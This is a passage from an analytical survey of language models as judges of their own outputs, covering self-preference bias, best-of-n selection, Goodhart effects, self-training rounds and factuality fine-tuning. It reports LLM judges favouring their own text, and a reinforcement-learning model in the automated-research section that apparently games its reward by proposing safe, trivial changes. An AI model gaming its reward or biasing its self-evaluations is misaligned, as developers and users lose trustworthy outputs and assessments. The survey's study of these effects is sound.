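Most arguments are less demanding than critiques of decision theory, but people do not agree about them any more closely. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) studied 320 short arguments from online debates on questions such as whether television is better than books. Three experts had already rated each argument from 1 to 3 on 15 qualities, such as clarity, credibility and whether the premises are enough to support the conclusion. The researchers also collected ratings from students and from two 2023 models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM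 2.

They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, about 0 when ratings are random, and negative when raters systematically contradict each other. It was 0.40 among the experts and 0.37 among the students. The students' figure is slightly inflated because, when an argument had more than three student ratings, the researchers kept the three that agreed most closely. Between experts and students, alpha was only 0.25.

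PaLM 2 agreed with itself almost perfectly over three runs, with an alpha of 0.98 or more when it gave a rating without an explanation. This agreement doesn't show that the ratings are accurate, because a judge that gave the same wrong ratings on every run would have an alpha of 1. The researchers nevertheless present it as a point in favour of model raters.

To compare the models with people, the researchers kept only the arguments to which all three experts, or all three students, had given the same rating. For overall quality, the experts were unanimous on 134 arguments. Leaving out the arguments that people disagreed on makes the test easier. The highest agreement was 0.71, for PaLM 2 on whether the language was appropriate and on whether the argument helped to settle the issue. GPT-3.5 and the experts systematically disagreed on whether the premises were enough to draw the conclusion,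 which is the closest of the 15 qualities to validity in the informal sense.

The level of the scores also depended on the instructions. GPT-3.5 gave mostly medium ratings when the prompt used the experts' definitions, and more high ratings when it used the simplified definitions written for students. A threshold set for one prompt may therefore not suit another.

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also suggest adding model ratings to human ones, because adding five PaLM 2 ratings raised the experts' alpha from 0.40 to 0.50. I would give this little weight here, because adding only one PaLM 2 rating lowered alpha to 0.37, and five nearly identical ratings raise average agreement just by matching one another.

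### Self-scores against an answer key

Researchers can test self-scores without human raters when a question has a known answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models answer a question and then give the probability that their answer was true, which is self-scoring in the strict sense. The probabilities were informative on a wide range of tasks, and larger models gave better ones. They also improved when the model was shown several of its other answers to the question before judging one. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before giving one. This worked less well on unfamiliar kinds of question, where the predictions were poorly calibrated.

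Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested newer models using comparisons between answers instead of probabilities. Eleven models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, judged their own answers against those of seven other models on maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks, seeing each pair in both orders. To measure accuracy, the researchers used only the pairs with exactly one correct answer. Models that solved more of the problems also picked the correct answer more often, with correlations of 0.80 for maths, 0.71 for facts and 0.90 for code.

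Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, found the same pattern for open-ended requests. They ranked 15 models by the quality of their responses and again by how well they judged responses, using GPT-4o's judgements as the standard for both. The two rankings correlated at 0.97 on a set of difficult, mostly technical requests and at 0.84 on a more open-ended set. These figures exclude more than half of the comparisons, because GPT-4o's verdict on them changed when the responses swapped places. With those comparisons included, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.74.

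A high correlation between rankings means that a better writer is usually a better judge, but all the models may still judge poorly. Suppose three models write a sound argument 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, and pick the better of two arguments 52%, 55% and 58% of the time. The rankings match perfectly, yet all three are poor judges. The models that Liu and colleagues tested differed widely. On their benchmark, which measures agreement with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80.8 and Llama 3 8B scored 6.4.

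### Do models favour their own text?

A judge shows self-preference if it scores its own text above equally good text from others. Reports of this go back to at least 2023. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites early work in which model judges agreed well with people but also favoured long answers, answers in a particular position, and their own answers.

Self-preference is hard to measure because it is hard to establish that two texts are equally good. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between their own summaries and those written by the other models or by people. They could detect self-preference without human ratings by adding together the scores that two models gave their own summaries when comparing them with each other's. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries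 a 70% chance of being better than Llama 2's, and Llama 2 gives its own a 60% chance of being better than GPT-4's, the total is 130%. Two unbiased judges who agreed about quality would reach 100%. The total was above 100% for every pair of models.

The order of the summaries also had a large effect. When the two were swapped, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. The researchers averaged over both orders to cancel this out, but a training loop that used Llama 2 and compared each pair only once would be training largely on position.

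Panickssery and colleagues suspected that the models favoured their own summaries because they recognised them. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so over 90% of the time, and their self-preference rose roughly in proportion to recognition. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also switched their preference when the researchers swapped the authorship labels on the summaries. The researchers regard these results as evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes self-preference.

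A model may also favour its own text because that text is better. Chen and colleagues used an answer key to check when this was true. On maths problems where exactly one answer was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the times it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

These figures are compatible because the model's answer was rarely the wrong one. For example, the model's answer might be correct in 95 of 100 such pairs. If it chooses its own answer in all 95 and in 4 of the other 5, then 96% of its choices in its own favour are correct (95 out of 99), but it has missed 80% of its own mistakes. A model can therefore have high overall accuracy and still fail almost completely on the cases where a check is most needed.

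Even the 86% may not be self-preference. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to judge answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. If the judge chooses the other model's wrong answer just as often, its mistake isn't caused by a preference for its own work.

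For open-ended requests without an answer key, three other models voted on which response was better, a method taken from *Beyond the Surface* (2025). The table shows the results on these requests for Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The middle column is the average probability the judge gave its own response when the vote favored the other one. The last column is that average minus the probability the judge gave to similarly inferior responses written by other models.

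| Parameters | Probability for own inferior response | Excess over other models' responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest models were close to guessing and showed no preference for their own responses. The larger ones made fewer mistakes, but authorship explained more of the mistakes that remained. Across 16 models and nine datasets, about half of the earlier findings of self-preference lost statistical significance after this correction. So the four re-examined studies from 2024 and 2025, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, probably exaggerated self-preference, but the more capable models still show it.

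Chen and colleagues found that models chose their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned at length first. But Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that reasoning reduces the bias after their correction.

In a self-training loop, the same model usually writes all the candidate answers, so a bonus for its own text would raise all their scores equally. This would matter only if the developer used a score threshold or mixed in answers written by people.

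A related bias could still affect the ranking. *Who Judges Matters* cites studies that link self-preference to how predictable the judge finds a text. A judge that favours predictable text will favour the most typical of its own candidates, as likelihood scores do. *Beyond the Surface* also found that a response's style influences self-preference, and candidates from one model can differ in style.

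Mistakes that come from uncertainty aren't much better for the training loop than mistakes that come from self-preference. If the model can't tell which candidate is correct and scores a wrong one highest, the developer still trains on the wrong one. But random mistakes partly cancel out over many prompts, while a consistent bias pushes the training in one direction.

### Which tasks show good agreement

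Agreement is best on questions with a definite answer that the model can usually find for itself. The form of the question seems to matter more than its subject. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions correctly in a multiple-choice test of decision theory that Cooper and colleagues published with the new version of LMCA. Decision theory is also one of the main subjects of the LMCA critiques, but on those critiques even the best models fall well short of the experts' estimated ceiling.

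For open-ended writing and everyday arguments, the reported agreement depends heavily on which cases the researchers leave out. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept only arguments on which people were unanimous, and Liu and colleagues dropped comparisons on which GPT-4o gave inconsistent verdicts. The small Gemma model matched crowd raters on about 82% of moral arguments, counting only those on which its verdict was stable. A developer can also leave out unstable verdicts, though this leaves less training data, but would need human ratings to identify the arguments on which people disagree.

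Agreement is weakest on whether a piece of reasoning is valid. For each of 20 concepts, Drucker and Mahowald had one copy of a model propose counterexamples to a philosophical definition and another copy repair the definition. Experts judged many of the counterexamples invalid.

Some of the disagreement on such tasks is noise in the human ratings. When the LMCA raters discussed why one had rated a critique's strength 0.4 and another 0.6, for example, they occasionally found no concrete reason. Near the ends of the scale, they could usually give a definite reason even for a difference as small as 0.01 versus 0.1. Qwen's worst errors were at the bottom of the scale, where it scored critiques at 0.9 that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, so noise in the human ratings can't explain them.

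## How much can selecting on an imperfect self-score improve validity?

Selecting on self-scores can improve validity even though they correlate only weakly with human ratings of open-ended reasoning. The gain depends on the number of candidates and on how strongly self-scores correlate with validity among candidates for the same prompt.

### Choosing the best of *n*

Suppose the model writes *n* arguments for one prompt. We measure the self-score *S* and the validity *V* of each in standard deviations from the average, and assume that the two are jointly normal with correlation *r*. Then

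*V* = *rS* + √(1 − *r*²) · *E*

where *E* is a standard normal variable independent of *S*. It stands for everything about an argument's validity that the self-score misses.

The developer keeps the argument with the highest *S*. Let *m*(*n*) be the average value of the largest of *n* independent standard normal numbers, which is 1.03 for *n* = 4 and 1.42 for *n* = 8. The chosen argument's self-score averages *m*(*n*). The choice depends only on *S*, so *E* still averages zero, and the argument's validity averages *r* · *m*(*n*). With eight candidates and a correlation of 0.3, selection raises the average self-score by 1.42 standard deviations and average validity by 0.43.

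This gap of one standard deviation appears even though the model hasn't changed and nothing has deceived the judge. An argument scores highest of eight partly because it is good and partly because the judge's error happened to raise its score. About a third of the chosen arguments are still less valid than the average candidate.

The table gives the gain in validity for other correlations, again in standard deviations. The second column is the share of pairs the judge would order correctly, which is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π under the same assumptions.

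| Correlation *r* | Pairs in the right order | Gain, *n* = 4 | Gain, *n* = 8 | Gain, *n* = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.51 | 0.71 | 1.17 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.64 |

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same normal model to calculate how much true reward a developer loses at a given pairwise accuracy. Improving the judge increases the gain far more than adding candidates does. Raising *r* from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the gain at *n* = 8, and matching that gain with the old judge would take more than 250 candidates per prompt.

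*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) has an equivalent formula for a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. When the score rises by some amount, expected quality rises by the fraction

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

of that amount. This fraction equals *r*², so for *r* = 0.3 only 9% of the rise is real. The figure is lower than 30% because both quantities are now in the same units, and the noisy score varies 3.3 times as much as quality does. A rise of 1.42 standard deviations in the score is 4.7 standard deviations of quality, and 9% of that is 0.43, as before. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) expresses the same thing as a noise-to-signal ratio, √(1/*r*² − 1). At *r* = 0.3 it is 3.2, so the judge's errors are about three times as large as the differences it is supposed to detect.

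### Where the normal model fails

If the errors are independent and normal, and *r* is positive, selecting more strictly always improves validity a little more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports experiments in which true reward did not keep rising with the score, and concludes that another kind of error must have been involved.

The error in the score may depend on validity. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) allows for this, and finds that optimising the score still improves the true goal if the error varies less than the goal does. When the error varies more, a judge can overrate bad arguments so much that its scores correlate negatively with validity. Qwen made this type of error when it gave worthless critiques inflated scores, although it still ranked critiques better than chance.

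The same paper shows that the correlation between score and goal shrinks towards zero among the highest scores, even while the goal keeps improving. If *r* is 0.3 over all candidates, it is only about 0.13 among the top-scoring tenth. A developer who tested the judge only on arguments it had scored highly would see almost no relationship and might wrongly conclude that the judge was useless.

Rare failures can do more damage. Suppose that 2% of a model's arguments contain something that always gets the top score, such as an invented statistic, and that these arguments are on average two standard deviations less valid than the rest. On the rest, the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with validity. With four candidates, the chance of including at least one bad argument is 8%, and the chosen argument is on average 0.13 standard deviations better than an ordinary one. With 64 candidates,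 the chance is 73%, and the chosen argument is on average 1.26 standard deviations worse than an ordinary one. A test on a hundred arguments would include only about two bad ones, so the developer could easily miss the problem.

The normal model also has no maximum score. Written ratings bunch at the top of the scale, so adding more candidates soon stops helping.

Finally, *r* has to be the correlation among responses to the same prompt. A judge might score all arguments about easy topics high and all arguments about hard topics low. Its scores could then correlate well with validity over the whole dataset without helping to choose among four arguments for free buses. Song and colleagues therefore guarantee a gain from selection only if, on every prompt, the weight given to each response correlates positively with the response's quality.

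### When an output is simply valid or invalid

A proof or a factual answer is often either right or wrong, and the judge either passes it or rejects it. Suppose 40% of the candidates are valid, and the judge passes 70% of the valid ones and 40% of the invalid ones. Out of 100 candidates, it passes 28 valid and 24 invalid ones, so 54% of those it passes are valid.

The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

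odds after selection = odds before selection × (pass rate of valid candidates / pass rate of invalid candidates)

Here the odds that a candidate is valid rise from 40:60, or 0.67, to 0.67 × 1.75 = 1.17, so 54% of the selected set is valid. The two pass rates affect this share only through their ratio. A stricter judge that passed 35% of the valid candidates and 20% of the invalid ones would produce the same share, but from half as many examples. A judge that passes valid and invalid candidates at the same rate leaves the share at 40%, however strict it is.

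Validity after selection also depends on the share of candidates that were valid beforehand. If 5% of the candidates for a prompt are valid, selecting with the first judge raises that to 8%, so almost everything the model trains on for its hardest prompts would still be invalid.

### Can models pick out their own best answers?

Self-training requires the answers a model picks to be better, on average, than the answers it writes. Researchers often say that the model must be better at judging than at writing, which is true in this sense, but its accuracy as a judge can be lower than the percentage of its answers that are valid. For example, suppose 90% of a model's answers are valid, and it passes 60% of the valid ones and 50% of the invalid ones. Only 59% of its verdicts are right, but selection still raises validity from 90% to 91.5%.

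Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, measured the difference directly. They sampled several answers to each question, scored one picked at random, and then had the same model choose the best answer. The discrimination–generation difference is the chosen answer's score minus the random one's. They tested 14 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and several Llama models, on maths, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions.

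The average difference was −0.8 percentage points on maths, −1.0 on trivia and close to zero on the other two tasks. Llama 2 70B Chat scored 42.5% on maths when its answers were picked at random and 36.6% when it picked them itself. Only two comparisons, both on trivia, showed a statistically significant gain. Longer prompts with more worked examples made little difference.

Song and colleagues measured nearly the same quantity and got a more encouraging result. Their *generation–verification gap* is the average quality of the selected responses minus the average quality of all responses. In the example where selection raised validity from 40% to 54%, the gap is 14 points. They also divide the gap by the room for improvement to get a *relative gap*, which in the example is 14/60, or 23%. If training reproduces the selected set well, the model improves by about the size of the generation–verification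 gap.

On maths problems, nearly every scoring method gave the smallest models no gain, while larger models did gain. With the better methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in the model's initial training. When one model judged another's answers, the gap was larger for stronger judges and smaller for stronger writers, whose mistakes are harder to spot.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Jiang and colleagues' null hypothesis was that models are no better at choosing responses than at writing them. In most cases they couldn't reject it, but that doesn't show it is true. Llama 2 70B gained 2.2 points on maths, which was not statistically significant. In one set of results from Song and colleagues, Qwen models with 7 and 72 billion parameters gained only 2 to 5 points from single checks. Their experiment was also more favourable to selection,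 with 128 responses per question and thresholds tuned using known answers. Jiang and colleagues used a low temperature, so many sets of responses must have contained little to choose between. Both groups found that stronger models do better. The four strongest models that Jiang and colleagues tested scored slightly higher at choosing than at writing on nearly every task.

The benefit of selection also depends on the kind of wrong answers the model must reject. When Jiang and colleagues replaced wrong trivia answers with answers to unrelated questions, models were much better at choosing correct answers than at writing them. In a real training loop, though, the wrong answers come from the same model that judges them, and it tends to rate their errors as plausible.

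Selection barely helps on some tasks. Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models on factual questions, and the gain from selection stayed below one point for every size, even though the largest model answered 41% correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact can't check an answer about it either. On 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained, even though checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. Selection raised the share of puzzles Qwen-2 72B solved from 9% to 26%. The smaller models apparently couldn't do even the easy check.

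Combining checks helps when they make different mistakes. For Qwen-2 72B, three scoring methods used separately had gaps of 2.4, 2.5 and 2.1 points, while keeping only responses that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points. Two checks with independent errors, each as good as the judge in the earlier example, would raise validity from 40% to 67%.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model can improve by training on its own output, without outside information, because it already contains better answers than it usually produces and training makes those answers more likely. They call this *sharpening*, which means shifting a model's probability towards the responses it scores highest.

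The theorems use the simplest self-score, the log-likelihood of the whole response. Even this score can provide information that ordinary sampling doesn't. Suppose a model starts an answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "Yes" it has three equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 20%. After "No" it nearly always continues the same way, which gives that answer a probability of 36%. Software that picks the most probable token at each step would start with "Yes" and miss the most probable answer. Finding that answer among all possible texts can be extremely hard, but computing the likelihood of any given text is easy. The model can therefore sample many responses, keep the most likely one, and train on it so that one sample is enough next time.

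This works only if the top response turns up among the samples. Huang, Block and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of

1 / (probability of the model's most likely response)

If that response has a probability of 1 in 20 on every prompt, the coefficient is 20. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that can only sample responses and read their likelihoods needs a number of samples at least proportional to the coefficient. Fine-tuning on the best of *n* comes close to this minimum. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can go below it, but only under extra assumptions about the model.

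The theorems concern the model's most likely response, which is not necessarily a valid one. Huang, Block and colleagues assume that likely responses tend to be valid, and test this by experiment. In tests of seven models on six tasks, choosing the most likely of 50 responses often beat ordinary step-by-step decoding, and fine-tuning on such responses kept a significant part of the benefit. On maths problems, correct solutions by the small model Phi-3.5-Mini were noticeably more likely than incorrect ones. But in the PaLM-2 results on TruthfulQA, a truthful answer had the higher likelihood only 40% of the time, so sharpening that model would make it less truthful.

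### What later rounds add

The normal model also predicts the gains from repeating the loop. Suppose training copies the selected arguments perfectly, so that every argument from the new model is as good as the best of 8 from the old one. Taking the best of 8 again with the same judge is then equivalent to taking the best of 64 from the original model, and a third round is equivalent to taking the best of 512. With *r* = 0.3, validity rises by 0.43 in the first round, 0.28 in the second and 0.21 in the third. Each round makes good arguments more frequent but doesn't add any that the original model couldn't have written.

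The gains can stop even sooner when the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts. If it always gives the same verdict on the same text, everything that passed the first round will pass the second, and validity will stay at 54%. Further rounds help only to the extent that the new model writes different texts or the judge makes different mistakes.

Song and colleagues ran repeated rounds on school maths problems with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The generation–verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. When the score was the probability of the label "Correct", the gap vanished after one round. Some of the two smaller models' improvement in the first round came from learning to put the answer in the required format rather than from better reasoning.

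They also counted how often at least one of *k* samples was correct. This rate rose over the rounds when *k* was small but fell when *k* was large, possibly because the judge rejected rare correct answers and the model came to produce common wrong ones more often.

Gains also shrink when the filter is perfect, so a faulty judge can't be the whole explanation. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short programs that transform text, for example by turning a full name into initials. The model saw two examples of each transformation. An interpreter then ran its programs on further examples, and only programs that got those right too went into the training set, so the selection used no self-score.

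Strozzi ran the process four times, with two rounds of training each time, and counted the tasks where at least one of eight programs was correct.

| Tasks | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | 7.2 points | 1.9 points |
| Harder | 5.1 points | 2.8 points |

In all four runs, the gain was smaller in the second round than in the first. An earlier analysis of one run had suggested that gains on the harder tasks were growing, but Strozzi found no such trend when comparing the four runs.

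Training made the model more likely to solve a task within 8 attempts but less likely to solve it within 64. With 8 attempts per task, the trained model solved 53.0% of the easier tasks and the starting model solved 46.0%. With 64 attempts, the trained model solved 61.5% and the starting model solved 68.0%. The ranking reversed in the same way on the harder tasks, and with 64 attempts the starting model beat the trained one in all four runs.

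Two rounds of self-training with one small model in one artificial language can't show that self-training never adds new abilities. Strozzi cites a study that used much longer reinforcement learning, with measures to keep the model exploring, and reported solutions to problems the original model never solved. He suggests that his loop couldn't do this because it could train only on correct programs the model had already written.

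His study also shows why selection becomes less useful as training goes on. He trained a separate copy of the model as a judge to choose among programs that fitted the two visible examples. On average, the judge's choices raised the share of tasks solved by 9.1 points over simply taking a program that fitted. In the runs where he broke the gain down, all of it came from tasks where the fitting programs disagreed on new inputs. As the writing model trained, its programs disagreed less often, so the judge's choice affected the result on fewer tasks.

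The trade-off between average and best results follows from the earlier formula. If the quality of a model's outputs is normal, the best of *k* is on average

mean + standard deviation × *m*(*k*)

Suppose training raises the mean from 0 to 0.43 and reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5. A single output then improves by 0.43 on average, but the expected best of eight falls from 1.42 to 0.43 + 0.71 = 1.14. Training has therefore helped if the user needs one decent argument, but not if they need the best of eight.

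Researchers who use a model to generate ideas usually need the best idea of many. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model proposed improvements to two programs that train language models. Other software implemented and ran each proposal, and the measured result was the reward. On the first program, average accuracy rose from 25% to 34% over 40 rounds of reinforcement learning, but the best result in each round fluctuated without improving overall.

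The average was well below the 48% that the unmodified program achieved, partly because proposals that failed to run scored zero. The model could therefore raise its reward by proposing simple changes that were sure to run, and it seems to have learned to do that. On the second program, two common ideas made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 at the end. The model also reasoned for less time before each proposal. In the early rounds, proposals that followed long reasoning had been more likely to fail. The researchers tried rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar proposals, but saw no clear benefit and stopped those runs early.

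Search without training did better at finding good ideas. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed changes to the first program using the results of earlier attempts, its best idea reached 69.4%. Claude is a different and stronger model than the trained one, so the improvement may not be due to search alone. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford thesis that also reports the reinforcement-learning result, uses this kind of search as its route to AI systems that design better AI.

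### Do the 2026 guarantees apply?

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about repeated rounds. They claim to give the first rigorous guarantees for models that repeatedly train on their own rewards, and argue that several rounds can make up for a poor initial model. The reward in their analysis is the log-likelihood that the current model gives its own response, so it changes every round.

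Their main theorem limits how often the final model is unsure of itself. Apart from logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which its most likely response has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most on the order of

(1 / (γδ√*N*)) · [ 1/√*c* + √κ₀ / (1 + √(*Nc*))^((*T* − 1)/2) ]

*N* is the number of training examples per round and *T* is the number of rounds. κ₀ is the starting model's coverage coefficient, and it is large when the model is unsure of its answers. The constant *c* is the lowest probability that the model gives its top response on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially as *T* grows, which is the basis for the claim that the loop overcomes a poor start.

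The theorem guarantees that the model becomes steadily more confident, but it doesn't cover whether the answers are correct. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" with probability 0.5, "Canberra" with 0.4 and "Melbourne" with 0.1. An ideal update with this reward raises each probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales them. If the power is 2, the probability of "Sydney" goes from 0.50 to 0.60, 0.71 and 0.86 over three rounds. With each round, the model becomes more confident and less likely to answer correctly. Fu and colleagues accurately describe the early rounds as building internal consistency, but they don't show that this improves validity.

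Even the claim about poor starting models is weaker than it looks, because the definition of *c* covers every round, including the starting model before any training. Since no top response has a probability below *c*, the average of 1/probability can't exceed 1/*c*, so √κ₀ is never larger than 1/√*c*. The term that shrinks with more rounds is therefore never larger than the term that doesn't, and removing it can at most halve the bound. Leaving the starting model out of *c* would avoid this objection, but the theorem would then assume that the model stays reasonably confident in all later rounds, which is close to what it is meant to prove.

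The assumptions are also hard to meet for long texts. The earlier 100-token argument, with a probability of 0.8 for every token, has a total probability of about 2 in 10 billion, and if it is the model's top response, *c* is no larger. With γδ = 1, the bound is then uninformative unless each round has more than 5 billion examples. The margin γ can also be very small, because two versions of an argument that differ by one comma can have almost the same probability. Fu and colleagues dismiss exact ties as negligible, but a near-tie still makes γ tiny and the bound enormous. A multiple-choice question with one answer much more probable than the rest would easily avoid both problems.

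The original self-rewarding experiments scored responses by prompting the model to grade them instead of using their likelihood, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly. Fu and colleagues note that such experiments show large early gains followed by a plateau, as their formula predicts. A judge that runs out of mistakes it can detect would produce the same pattern, and so would the perfect filter in Strozzi's study.

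## Does validity improve where answers can be checked?

The theorem of Fu and colleagues can't distinguish a model that becomes more accurate from one that only becomes more confident. Researchers have tested for the difference on factual claims and maths problems by hiding the answer key during training and using it only to check the model afterwards. Accuracy usually rose, at least at first, but part of the rise often had little to do with the self-scores.

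### Factual claims

Professional fact-checkers take about nine minutes to check one short biography. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used a model's own confidence instead of fact-checkers. They had the 7-billion-parameter Llama-1 write ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. They scored each text in four steps.

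1. GPT-3.5 split the text into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello".
2. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"
3. Llama-1 answered each question 20 times, and software grouped the matching answers.
4. The share of answers in the largest group became the claim's score, and the average over all claims became the text's score.

The researchers then paired the texts written for the same prompt, marked the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred, and ran one round of DPO.

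This score measures how consistent the model's answers are, not whether the text agrees with them. If a biography claims that Yo-Yo Ma plays the flute, and 18 of the 20 answers are "cello", the false claim scores 0.9. The method works only to the extent that texts contain fewer mistakes when the model answers questions about their topics consistently.

The table shows the percentage of claims that were correct according to FactScore, an automatic checker that compares claims with Wikipedia. The "before" model had already received some fine-tuning on all the sampled texts, whatever their scores. The last column shows the results when FactScore also supplied the training scores.

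| Model and task | Before | Trained on confidence | Trained on FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 56.8 | 78.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama-1, medical | 63.0 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 70.1 | 84.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama-2, medical | 63.5 | 70.4 | 78.3 |

Only the Llama-1 rows are strictly self-training, because Llama-1 also supplied the confidence scores for Llama-2. On biographies, Llama-1's false claims fell from 12.2 to 2.9 per text, while its true claims fell from 13.8 to 10.6. On medical questions, its false claims rose from 6.3 to 6.9, and the percentage of claims that were true improved only because true claims rose by a slightly larger proportion.

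FactScore could be wrong, so Tian and colleagues hired people to check some of Llama-1's texts against Wikipedia. In the human checks, biographies from the model trained on FactScore were 84.6% correct, up from 58.2%. FactScore's figures were too high, at 92.1%, up from 66.9%, but they showed about the same gain. For medical answers, the gain was 17.6 points in the human checks and 27.2 points by FactScore.

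Nobody ran this check on the model trained on its own confidence. The omission matters less than it would if FactScore had been that model's reward, because training could not directly teach the model to exploit the checker's mistakes.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares self-filtered text with verified text more thoroughly. Three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, wrote about people, the plots of books and films, and medical terms. A separate model split the texts into claims, a filter removed some of the claims, and another model joined the rest into new training texts. If the filter removed every claim, the training text became a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, I don't know much about" followed by the subject.

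One filter kept the claims that an automatic checker, MiniCheck, judged to be supported by Wikipedia. The other used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from the model's internal activations. The researchers treat the probe's output as the model's own belief, but they trained the probe on MiniCheck's labels for claims about 151 to 250 further subjects in each domain. The probe is therefore closer to a trained verifier than to prompting the model for a score.

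The researchers kept the same number of claims in every version of a training text, so that no version had the advantage of being shorter. They also included a filter that kept claims at random. After one round of fine-tuning, MiniCheck judged these percentages of the models' claims about new subjects to be correct:

| Model | Domain | Untrained | Wikipedia text | Wikipedia text, probe | Own text, random | Own text, Wikipedia check | Own text, probe |
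|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | People | 29.6 | 54.9 | 66.9 | 53.4 | 69.5 | 76.6 |
| Mistral | Plots | 13.6 | 34.4 | 64.8 | 52.1 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Mistral | Medical | 34.6 | 56.8 | 64.1 | 41.1 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Gemma | People | 25.5 | 36.2 | 42.6 | 43.3 | 57.8 | 62.1 |
| Gemma | Plots | 28.7 | 21.4 | 36.9 | 34.5 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| Gemma | Medical | 43.6 | 44.1 | 54.8 | 47.9 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
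| Llama 2 | People | 31.6 | 32.9 | – | 42.2 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 2 | Plots | 47.4 | 25.8 | 37.3 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Llama 2 | Medical | 33.2 | 48.9 | 54.7 | 41.2 | 57.9 | 65.1 |

(The dash marks a case in which the probe rejected every claim.)

Training on the model's own text, filtered by the probe, gave the best result in all nine rows, though for Llama 2 on plots the lead was only 0.1 points. It beat training on unfiltered Wikipedia text by 12 to 37 points, even though MiniCheck found no support for 14% to 37% of the claims in the filtered text. Training on Wikipedia text made two of the models less accurate about plots.

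The researchers attribute this to the many facts in Wikipedia that the model doesn't know. Training it to state such facts teaches it to make specific claims about unfamiliar subjects, and on new subjects those claims are often false. In line with this, the probe's advantage over the Wikipedia check was generally largest for the subjects that appear least often in a large collection of web text.

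Averaged over the nine rows, the probe-filtered models gained 32.6 points over the untrained ones, and the randomly filtered models gained 13.2. Random filtering doesn't judge claims, so about 40% of the improvement came from writing less, refusing more often, or other side effects of the training. The remaining 19.5 points are good evidence that the probe's verdicts carried information about truth. The probe's lead over the Wikipedia check was much smaller, at 4.8 points.

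The models' answers became more accurate but less detailed. Mistral's biographies fell from 63 claims to between 10 and 11, and its refusals rose from 1% to 29%. Multiplying the number of claims by the percentage correct suggests that a typical biography went from about 19 true claims to 8. Many of those were also vague. Among claims about George Washington, only the probe accepted "His mother remarried", and only the Wikipedia check accepted "Washington was born at Popes Creek Landing."

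MiniCheck is only about 83% accurate on claims that people have labelled, and it sometimes rejects true claims because they are vague. For example, the probe accepted but MiniCheck rejected the claim that Karl Georg von Raumer, a geologist born in the eighteenth century, had died. MiniCheck therefore probably underestimates the accuracy of the probe-filtered training text.

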